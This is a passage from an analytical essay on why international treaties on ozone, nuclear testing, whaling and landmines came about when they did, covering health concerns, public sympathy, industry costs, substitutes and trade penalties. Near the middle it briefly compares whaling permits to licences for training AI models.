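The dates support him. While delegates were settling the last compromises in Montreal, scientists were flying a converted spy plane over Antarctica to find out what was causing the hole. They announced preliminary results about two weeks after the signing, and the scientific panel that connected the hole to CFCs reported in March 1988. The hole cannot explain the timetable either, because the Vienna resolution had called for a 1987 conference in March 1985, before the hole was widely known.

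*Ozone and climate governance*, by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), gives the hole a larger role. Before its discovery, people spoke of the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin. The word "hole" made the problem sound urgent, and the unexpected discovery focused policymakers' attention. Such attention doesn't depend on proof of the cause. A minister who saw the satellite images on the news could feel pressure to reach an agreement even if the delegates never relied on those images in the talks.

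Positions did shift after 1985. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. But Grundmann offers another explanation, which is that the spray-can ban had put American producers at a disadvantage and they wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. He had already argued in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998) that neither corporate profit nor scientific consensus alone can explain the treaty.

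Benedick and Grundmann also disagree about the March 1988 report. Benedick says it implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", while Grundmann says the panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but did not agree on why. They seem to be describing different parts of the evidence. The case against CFCs was strongest over Antarctica, where the expedition had measured chlorine and ozone together, while Grundmann is writing about the small decline elsewhere.

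It is hard to say how much the ozone hole sped up the first agreement in 1987. It probably made failure more embarrassing for governments, but their conference was already scheduled. Its influence on the later changes is much clearer. Once scientists had tied the hole to chlorine, they calculated that merely stabilising atmospheric chlorine would make the hole permanent. Chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to about two, which a 50 percent cut in CFCs could not achieve, and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out. The later changes account for more than half of the cancers that the EPA expects the treaty to prevent. So the hole may have done more to strengthen the treaty than to speed up the original protocol.

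### Strontium-90 and the test ban of 1963

The first treaty to limit nuclear testing also followed years of public worry about cancer. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests, and in September one of the boat's crew died.

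Public concern in the following years centred on strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of about 29 years. It settles on pasture, where cows eat it and pass it into their milk. Because it chemically resembles calcium, children who drink the milk build it into their growing bones and teeth. It then irradiates the bone and marrow, which can lead to bone cancer or leukaemia.

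In December 1958, a group of scientists and other residents of St. Louis began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth. Families eventually gave about 300,000. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had increased in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Milk teeth form around the time of birth and fall out at about six or later, so these teeth reflected exposure to fallout from before the largest tests, and parents could expect younger children to have absorbed more. The survey measured how much of a dangerous substance children had absorbed and, like the ozone models, did not count sick people.

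Diplomats had been negotiating for most of that time. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened talks on a test ban in Geneva in October 1958, and all three soon suspended their tests. They could not agree on inspections. Governments could detect explosions in the air from a long way off, but an underground explosion could look like a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

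One way round this was to ban only the tests that everyone could detect. In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned it down. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and their governments proposed a draft treaty in August 1962. Khrushchev's government rejected both. The two superpowers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any previous year.

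In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Afterwards Kennedy and Khrushchev looked for something they could agree on and tried again for a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that talks would be held in Moscow, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that still allowed underground tests. The talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a text ten days later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

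The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country's territory. It has no provisions for inspections.

The treaty came just over nine months after the missile crisis and more than nine years after Nehru's appeal. Health linkage can't explain why agreement came in 1963, because people were already worried about fallout in milk when Khrushchev refused much the same deal in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The missile crisis explains the timing better, though it had nothing to do with fallout. It made nuclear war vivid, and the leaders responded with the one nuclear agreement that was nearly ready, much as Kingdon would have expected. It also helped that both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and that the Soviet Union's growing quarrel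 with China gave it a reason to improve relations with the West.

Health seems to have mattered as a reason governments could give the public. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he conceded that the number of children who would develop cancer from fallout might seem statistically small, but said that even one was too many. The treaty's text doesn't show how far health shaped the deal. Governments would have exempted underground tests if they cared only about fallout, because those tests release little of it, or if they cared only about avoiding inspections. The record of the talks favours the second explanation, since Kennedy and Macmillan had wanted a complete ban and gave it up when they couldn't settle the number of inspections.

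Because the treaty exempted underground tests, Kennedy could promise a vigorous programme of them to win over his military chiefs and doubtful senators, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history were underground, most of them after 1963. Strontium-90 in milk and teeth declined, but countries continued to develop new weapons.

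Governments could protect people's health from CFCs only by giving up the chemicals, so stronger evidence of harm led to stricter limits. They could remove most of the health danger from nuclear tests by moving the tests underground, which probably also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. The Soviet Union went on testing until 1990 and the United States until 1992. Governments adopted a comprehensive ban only in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

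## Sympathetic targets: whales and landmine victims

Strontium-90 frightened people largely because it collected in the bones of children, whom almost everyone wants to protect. Whales and people maimed by landmines are the usual examples of victims whose suffering led to a treaty through public sympathy. But governments took ten years to agree to stop commercial whaling, and only about one year to negotiate a ban on antipersonnel mines.

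The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known version of the argument in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of campaigns that span several countries. They argued that such campaigns succeed more often when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, and when a short, clear causal chain shows who is responsible. In one of their examples, as summarised on the reading-notes site adambrown.info, women's networks had campaigned on suffrage, discrimination and equality, but grew quickly only after they took up violence against women as a human rights issue. Keck and Sikkink suggest that the urge to protect the vulnerable may be instinctive and common to every culture.

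The same notes list circumcision among the earlier causes that drew less support, although it plainly involves bodily harm. So the way campaigners describe a harm must matter too. The claim is also about winning support, which does not guarantee a treaty. Guns injure far more people than landmines do, through a causal chain that anyone can follow, but governments have never come close to banning them.

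Whales fit the idea less well because they are not people. But the causal chain is very short, since a crew fires a harpoon and a whale dies. Icelandic authorities have found that a harpooned whale can take up to two hours to die, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

### From managing an industry to banning it

Governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946, and it entered into force in November 1948, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary* (2016). Its drafters described whale stocks as "great natural resources" and wanted to conserve them so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. The treaty created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose members set catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. Members can change the Schedule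 with three-quarters of the votes cast, without ratification, but a member that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change.

The early commission was a "whalers' club", in the words of EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*, and always set limits far above what the thin scientific evidence suggested. For decades it set a single Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales or six sei whales, so crews could go on killing the rarest species as long as the total stayed within the limit. Over the twentieth century, commercial whalers killed nearly three million whales and reduced many populations by up to 90 percent.

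In June 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Members of the International Whaling Commission adopted a compromise in 1974 that set catch limits for each stock according to its estimated size, but scientists often lacked the data to apply it. Meanwhile the public campaign grew. An album of humpback whale songs had come out in 1970, and in 1975 Greenpeace activists in small boats filmed themselves getting between Soviet harpoons and whales. When the commission met in Brighton, England, in 1982, a news crew filmed crowds outside chanting "Save the Whale" and signing a petition (Reuters 1982).

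At the July 1980 meeting, members had voted 14 to 6, with 4 abstentions, for a ban on hunting sperm whales, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. The 70 percent majority, not counting abstentions, was too small to pass the ban, but one switched vote would have carried it. Protesters burned a replica of the flag of Canada, which had no whaling industry.

Two years later the conservationist governments planned more carefully. A staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) describes the negotiations day by day. Five governments had submitted proposals to end commercial whaling, and the leading conservationists agreed beforehand to all back whichever one could win three-quarters of the votes. In committee they tested a version with a two-year delay, which passed by 19 votes to 6.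 They then took a milder proposal from the Seychelles, with a three-year delay, to the full commission.

The Seychelles proposal set the catch limit for every commercially hunted stock at zero. This had an advantage over simply suspending whaling, because resuming it would require a separate three-quarters majority for each stock, under the same voting rule that had previously protected the whaling countries.

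The proposal passed on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight members still had whaling industries. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against the ban, and Spain voted for it. The conservationists then had to make concessions on the limits for 1983. A committee had recommended drastically lower limits, but the full commission reversed most of the cuts and allowed about 12,000 whales to be killed, only about 2,000 fewer than before.

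The zero limits applied from the Antarctic season of 1985/86 and the coastal season of 1986. The vote came ten years after the Stockholm call, and the first season covered began more than thirteen years after it. The event clock has no starting point, because no single event set off the campaign. On the talks clock, the process took five days, from Monday to Friday, but only because the members already had a commission, dating from the 1940s, that could change the rules by vote.

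### What carried the vote

Sympathy best explains which whales the ban covered. During the meeting, the Seychelles delegate said it was "quite clear" that the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere were in no danger of extinction, yet his government's proposal ended commercial hunting of them too. St. Lucia's delegation compared killing sperm whales to "casting Rodin statues into dinner plates." A year earlier, members had banned the nonexplosive harpoon for minke whales because it kills slowly, although that rule did nothing to conserve any stock.

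Norway and Japan objected that the convention required members to base their decisions on scientific findings, and their objection had some merit for minke whales. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* attributes the decision to scientific uncertainty and differing views on whether whaling is acceptable.

Several other causes contributed to the ban. EBSCO attributes it largely to economics, because so few whales were left by the early 1980s that whaling was becoming unprofitable. Depletion probably does explain why only eight members had an industry to defend, but the industry still had value for them. Japanese and Soviet fleets killed nearly 5,000 minke whales in the Antarctic in the first season the ban was supposed to cover.

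Demand for whale products had also fallen, partly because industry had found other oils. WAMC reports that the Japanese ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and eat roughly 5,000 tons now. Some of this decline came after the ban, which itself made the meat scarcer, so only part of the decline could have helped bring about the ban.

The ban could not have passed without new members. The commission grew from 24 members in July 1980 to 39 two years later. Passing the ban required three-quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so with seven votes against, it needed at least 21 in favour. All seven opponents were already members in 1980, so at most 17 of the older members could have voted yes.

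Many of these were small states with no whaling industry, and their motives are hard to establish. Japan repeatedly questioned their credentials. A consultant to the Japan Whaling Association sent a cable to St. Lucia asking whether its delegates were genuine, and the meeting stopped until St. Lucia's prime minister confirmed that they were. Small states did not all stay on one side. In 2026 St. Lucia co-sponsored a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling (Alberts 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*), so any sympathy for whales that decided its 1982 vote did not last.

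American sanctions probably affected compliance more than the vote did. Under two US laws, the Secretary of Commerce could certify that a country was undermining the whaling convention. That country then automatically lost at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could ban imports of its fish. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union had objected to the ban by November 1982. The Animal Welfare Institute recounts that Japan gave up its objection in 1985 under American pressure, with effect from the 1987/88 season.

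By the standard Downs and colleagues use, the moratorium was deep for a few countries but required no change from most of the others. The United States, for example, had already ended its commercial whaling in 1972. Public sympathy in countries without whalers could win votes for the moratorium, but it put little direct pressure on the governments that would have to stop whaling.

### Objections, permits and departures

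Even so, the ban worked better than you might expect given its exemptions. The table uses figures from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Each year's total includes catches from the Antarctic season that began that year. The table leaves out hunting by indigenous peoples, which the moratorium allows.

| Year | Whales killed under an objection or reservation | Whales killed under special permits | Whales killed by Japan outside the IWC |
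|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | – |
| 1988 | 0 | 348 | – |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | – |
| 2022 | 729 | 0 | 270 |

Openly commercial whaling had stopped by 1988. Norway resumed it in 1993 under its old objection to the ban. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and later rejoined with a reservation that exempts it from the ban.

The special permits come from Article VIII of the 1946 convention, which lets any member authorise its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government that issues the permit sets the number of whales and the conditions. The commission's scientists can criticise a research plan but can't veto it. The convention requires permit holders to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so the meat can legally go on sale.

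The drafters in 1946 were trying to manage an industry, and they had little reason to worry about scientific permits because a whaling company could kill whales under an ordinary quota. Once that quota was zero, a scientific permit became valuable. Iceland issued permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Japan killed 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87 under its objection to the zero quota, then killed 273 there the next season under a scientific permit. The annual figures add up to about 17,600 whales killed under Japanese permits by 2019, some 12,000 of them in the Antarctic.

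Japanese officials said they needed the data to show that whale stocks could support hunting, and some of the research addressed real questions about whale populations. But the government that issued the permits also wanted commercial whaling to resume. A licence restrains an activity only if the issuer is willing to refuse it, and the same would be true of a licence to train AI models.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. Japan argued that the convention let each government decide what research required. In March 2014 the court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4. It held that a government's own view could not settle whether a permit was for scientific research, and it examined whether the design of the Antarctic programme was reasonable for its stated aims. It found that Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill, and noted that the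 programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 with little scientific output. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

Japanese whalers killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. The next season they returned under a new research programme and killed 335, up from 251 in the last season before the judgment. The court had ruled on only one programme and left Article VIII in place.

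In September 2018 the commission's members voted down a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again, and in 2019 Japan left. By leaving, it gave up the special permits that had allowed its Antarctic hunt, and it now hunts only in its own waters. Japan killed 640 whales under permits in 2018, counting the Antarctic season that began that year, and 307 in openly commercial hunts in 2020. Japan's withdrawal from the treaty roughly halved the number of whales it killed.

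The 1982 amendment, reproduced in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, called for members to review the ban by 1990 and consider setting other catch limits. They later agreed on a cautious method for calculating safe catches but have never used it to reopen commercial whaling. On the last day of the commission's Hobart meeting, which ended in October 2026, Grenada withdrew the resolution that St. Lucia had co-sponsored, after its supporters made no progress. Iceland's government plans to submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

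The ban has therefore outlasted much of the scientific uncertainty that helped justify it. Sympathy seems to better explain why the ban has lasted than why the vote happened when it did, though the three-quarters rule also makes the ban hard to undo.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or disturbs it. Mines also stay in the ground after a war. In October 1992 six non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The causal chain from mine to injury was short, but responsibility was harder to assign, because the soldier who laid a mine might have gone home years before it killed anyone. Campaigners avoided this problem by blaming the weapon itself, which also gave them a simple demand, to ban it.

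Governments first addressed landmines in an existing forum, the review of a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. The review worked by consensus, so any result needed the agreement of the states that wanted to keep their mines. In May 1996 the governments agreed to new restrictions on how armies could use mines, but not to a ban.

That October, Canada invited governments that supported a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria drafted a text, which governments worked on at a series of meetings that ended in Oslo. The rules there allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the treaty. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and declined to sign when it did not get them.

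| | Commercial whaling | Antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| International call for a ban | June 1972 | October 1992 |
| Start of the successful talks | July 1982 | October 1996 |
| Adoption | July 1982 | September 1997 |
| Ban takes effect | 1985/86 season | March 1999 |
| Time from call to adoption | 10 years | 5 years |

In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must also destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. These duties are much heavier than those in the 1986 nuclear conventions.

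No salient crisis preceded the talks. Armies had been laying mines for decades, and doctors and aid workers had been treating the victims for years. Princess Diana's walk through a minefield in Angola, the event people remember best, took place in January 1997, three months after Axworthy set his deadline, so it may have helped to keep the talks on schedule but can't explain why they started.

Human victims made the campaign possible, but the failed talks of May 1996 show that they were not enough to produce a quick ban. The second set of talks took place within a year and a half of the first and concerned the same victims. The main difference was that reluctant governments could stay away from the second talks but could not stop the others. Canada's method was faster because it gave up on universal membership.

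The 35 states outside the mine ban treaty include China, India, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Supporters argued that the treaty would stigmatise mines so strongly that even states outside it would use fewer, and for some years they seemed to be right. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) reports that mines caused about 25,000 casualties in 1999 and 3,300 in 2013. The earlier number was probably a rough estimate, so the real fall may have been smaller, and the end of several wars must account for part of it. Members did destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines.

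### Withdrawals since 2025

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 25 years. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). Their withdrawals took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

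Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine, which is still a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty while it fights Russia. It has since made and used new mines, including some it drops from drones. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions also apply in wartime. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's security committee, argued that his country could not stay bound by limits its enemy doesn't accept.

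Sympathy for the victims had not obviously weakened. More than 100 Nobel laureates opposed the withdrawals, and at least 80,000 people across Europe signed a petition against them. But the five governments had come to think mines would be more useful. Most of the members that joined in the 1990s had given up little security by renouncing mines, because they did not expect an invasion. Membership remains broad, with 162 states, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which have joined since the start of 2025.

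Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of those whose age is known were children. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

The rules for leaving may have encouraged the five to act when they did. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war by then, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

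## Costs, substitutes and trade penalties

The five governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty had come to think that the disadvantages of doing without mines were too great. Complying with the Montreal Protocol became cheaper over time, and no state has left it. When Dlal (2024) celebrated the protocol's anniversary on an online forum, another user replied that it was "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a handful of plants made the chemicals and industry could easily replace them. The economic evidence mostly supports this reply, although governments took thirteen years from the first warning to agree on the protocol. For the United States, the agreement cost very little compared with the harm it prevented, and some chemical companies expected to profit from it.

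### What the United States stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States championed the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, mainly because American officials expected the ozone treaty to bring their country far more than it cost and expected the opposite from Kyoto. He reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time of the ozone talks, in 1985 dollars, along with the ozone loss projected in each case.

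| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 in benefits for every dollar it spent, even if no other country acted. If the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the true benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs.

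The United States used so much of the world's CFCs that its own cuts would have prevented about a third of the ozone loss expected by 2050. Growth elsewhere would have cancelled that gain later, so the last column shows almost no difference from American cuts by 2100. Acting alone would still have delayed the loss by several decades, and fewer Americans would have developed skin cancer. The treaty added $2,202 billion in benefits at no extra cost to the United States, so the government had good reason to want one even though it didn't need one to justify its own cuts.

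The totals are uncertain. They rest on a projection that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165, compared with about 200,000 if the world halved its CFC use. Much of the value therefore lay far in the future, and the economists used a fairly low discount rate, so they counted future harm nearly as heavily as present harm. Sunstein also gives a rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits up to 2060 and $235 billion in costs. Those benefits are less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone over its longer period. The two estimates are too different to compare closely, but the benefits far exceed the costs in both.

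A cost-benefit study seems to have influenced the Reagan administration's decision on controls, though ridicule over hats and sunglasses also hurt the opponents of controls within the administration. The White House budget office, which was sceptical of strict limits, disagreed with the EPA, which wanted them, until the president's Council of Economic Advisers did its own study. The Council found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, using either the EPA's cost estimates or the industry's. Benedick called the study "a major break".

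Prominent economic analyses suggested that the United States would lose on balance from the Kyoto Protocol even if every party complied. The Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously, but in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against the kind of climate treaty that Kyoto became. The European governments that had been slow to act on ozone, above all Britain's, were among the keenest to act on climate. Expected costs can explain these reversals, while a general American or European attitude to environmental treaties can't. Still, two treaties are a small sample. In a 2008 response to Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems, and he doubted that cost-benefit analysis is a reliable method.

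### DuPont and the substitutes

Few companies produced CFCs. Thirteen producers from around the world founded the industry's joint programmes to test replacements in late 1987 and early 1988, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. That isn't a complete count of producers, but it gives an idea of the scale. Far more businesses used CFCs, from refrigerator repairers to electronics manufacturers, and most of them took little notice until governments had signed the treaty. So a few chemical companies largely determined what ministers heard about cost.

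The largest CFC producer was DuPont, an American company. In the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the case against CFCs was "purely speculative". In 1986 it announced its support for an international limit on the growth of emissions, which ended the industry's united opposition. DuPont was asking for much less than the treaty eventually required, since the industry's position in Washington was that a freeze might be justified but cuts were not.

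DuPont's reasons remain unclear. American producers may have wanted their European competitors to face the same rules, as Grundmann argues. Sunstein adds that CFCs were not especially profitable, that DuPont's reputation was at risk, and that American companies probably expected to do well in the replacement market. DuPont also warned that a partial agreement would let production move to countries that hadn't signed. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

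People still disagree about whether the substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty produced the substitutes. The blog post *Lessons from Ozone* argues that the treaty produced them, noting that DuPont had for years called alternatives technically impossible and then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed. Falkner thinks this kind of account gives governments too much credit. They never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on the companies to tell them which replacements were feasible and how soon, and set the later limits accordingly.

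DuPont's spending fits parts of both accounts. It spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, when Americans were first worried about spray cans. It revived the programme in 1986 and spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. The revival came before the treaty, but governments had already agreed in Vienna to aim for a protocol in 1987, so DuPont may well have been responding to a treaty it expected.

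Much of the disagreement is about when a substitute counts as existing. Shops sold replacements for most spray cans by the 1970s. Factories were already making HCFC-22, which is related to CFCs but does much less damage to ozone. The most promising coolant for refrigerators, HFC-134a, contains no chlorine, but nobody could yet make it on a commercial scale, and companies still had to test whether it was toxic. In 1988 the trade press expected no commercial production before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Chemists knew of the main candidates before the treaty, and the treaty seems to have brought them to market years sooner.

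The original protocol required a 50 percent cut, so companies didn't need a replacement for every use and could make much of the cut where replacement was easy. The figure was a compromise between the 95 percent cut that the United States had proposed and the freeze that the European Community preferred. Governments agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990, when replacements for the harder uses were close. This sequence supports Falkner's argument, because the required cuts deepened as the technology improved.

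The clearest sign of commercial influence came after 1987. DuPont and the French company Atochem expanded their production of HCFCs, transitional chemicals that still do some harm to ozone, while also developing HFCs. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), which had earlier helped turn its government against strict controls, moved more decisively into HFCs. By the early 1990s most European governments, though not France's, were campaigning for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the United States was more lenient. The two sides had nearly swapped positions within a few years, after their companies' investments changed but with no change in the risk of skin cancer.

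### Pushers and draggers

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta used this reasoning to predict which states will push for strict rules. In *National Self-interest* (2002), they sort states into four groups by how vulnerable each is to the environmental harm and how much it would cost each to reduce the pollution.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
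| **High cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with the other two groups in between. A state can change groups if new technology lowers its costs or if its leaders come to see the danger differently.

*The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) classes the United States as an intermediate on ozone because it rates both the country's vulnerability and its costs as high. The United States was vulnerable because it had a large light-skinned population and a high rate of skin cancer. The article measures costs as a share of national income, and the American economy used a great deal of CFCs. Yet the EPA's figure of $21 billion, spread over many years, was only about half of one percent of a single year's American output. With that figure, the United States would be classed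 as a pusher, which is how it behaved. The prediction therefore depends on a cost estimate that people are still disputing during the negotiation.

West Germany was classed as a dragger, with low vulnerability and high costs, but it too supported large cuts by the end of the talks. It later promised to phase out CFCs by 1995, after its government concluded that alternatives were close to commercial use for nearly all applications. Falling costs explain why it stopped resisting but not why it went further than its neighbours, because in this scheme a dragger whose costs fall becomes a bystander. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that countries with replacement technology to sell tend to favour stricter rules, which may explain why West Germany did.

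They report that the scheme's predictions were "largely borne out" for ozone but that it explained only the pushers on acid rain in Europe. When another researcher, Rowlands, applied it to 24 countries' positions on climate change, 11 behaved as predicted. He sorted the countries into three roles, so random guessing would have got about eight right. The scheme is a reasonable first guess at which countries will want a treaty and where negotiators will have to use offers or threats to get the others to join.

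### The treaty's machinery

The Montreal Protocol offered countries incentives to join and threatened trade penalties if they didn't. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty entered into force, and later had to stop exporting to them. Restrictions on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, followed. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to join too. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but members decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

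China and India complained, fairly, that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 percent of the CFCs. India was planning to expand its own CFC production. The protocol let developing countries increase their use up to a set ceiling for ten years, to meet basic domestic needs, and then gave them another ten years to halve that use.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply, but that alone did not satisfy the two largest, China and India. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay developing ones to switch to other chemicals and equipment. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, the fund had paid out more than $4 billion by 2023.

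Members can also tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. They try for consensus and can vote if that fails. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification, and a government can't exempt itself by objecting, as Norway did with the whaling ban. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members have adjusted the limits six times and amended the treaty five times. The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers HFCs, because these replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

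After a phase-out date, a government that wants to keep supplying a chemical for an essential use, such as CFCs in asthma inhalers, has to ask the other members. They are supposed to agree only if the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. Japan, by contrast, could exempt itself from the whaling ban by issuing its own permits.

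The ten-year delay made smuggling profitable, because factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs after rich countries had stopped, while millions of older refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed them. In 1997 members agreed to require licences for imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. Officials can now compare one country's export records with another's import records.

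### Why staying out became the worse choice

No world government can make a state join a treaty or comply with it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) concludes that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing: each state must find it in its own interest to join and comply, given what the others are doing. This is hard when every state benefits from the others' restraint, because a state that does nothing still gets that benefit.

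An example with invented numbers shows the problem and how a trade penalty can solve it. Suppose there are ten identical states. Each state that gives up CFCs bears a cost of 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself. If all ten give them up, each has a net gain of 15 (a benefit of 20 minus the cost of 5). But a state's own decision to give up CFCs adds only 2 to its benefit, so it is better off by 3 if it keeps using them, whatever the others do. All ten can work this out, so none gives up CFCs and none gains anything.

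Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 1 for every member. If n other states have already joined, the payoffs are:

joining: 2(n + 1) − 5

staying out without a penalty: 2n

staying out with the penalty: 2n − n = n

| Other states already in | Join | Stay out, no penalty | Stay out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
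| 9 | 15 | 18 | 9 |

Staying out is better in every row without the penalty, but with it, joining is better once more than three other states have joined. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing. It is still stable for nobody to join, but it is now also stable for everybody to join, and states need a way to get from the first outcome to the second.

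Two things helped the ozone negotiators. The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government risked being bound as part of a small group. The United States and a few others also had reason to cut their own consumption regardless of what other states did. Barrett lists ozone among the problems that resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating. Sunstein disagrees, because the United States gained from acting alone. Both can be right about different countries. If four of the ten states in the example would give up CFCs anyway, the other six do better by joining them.

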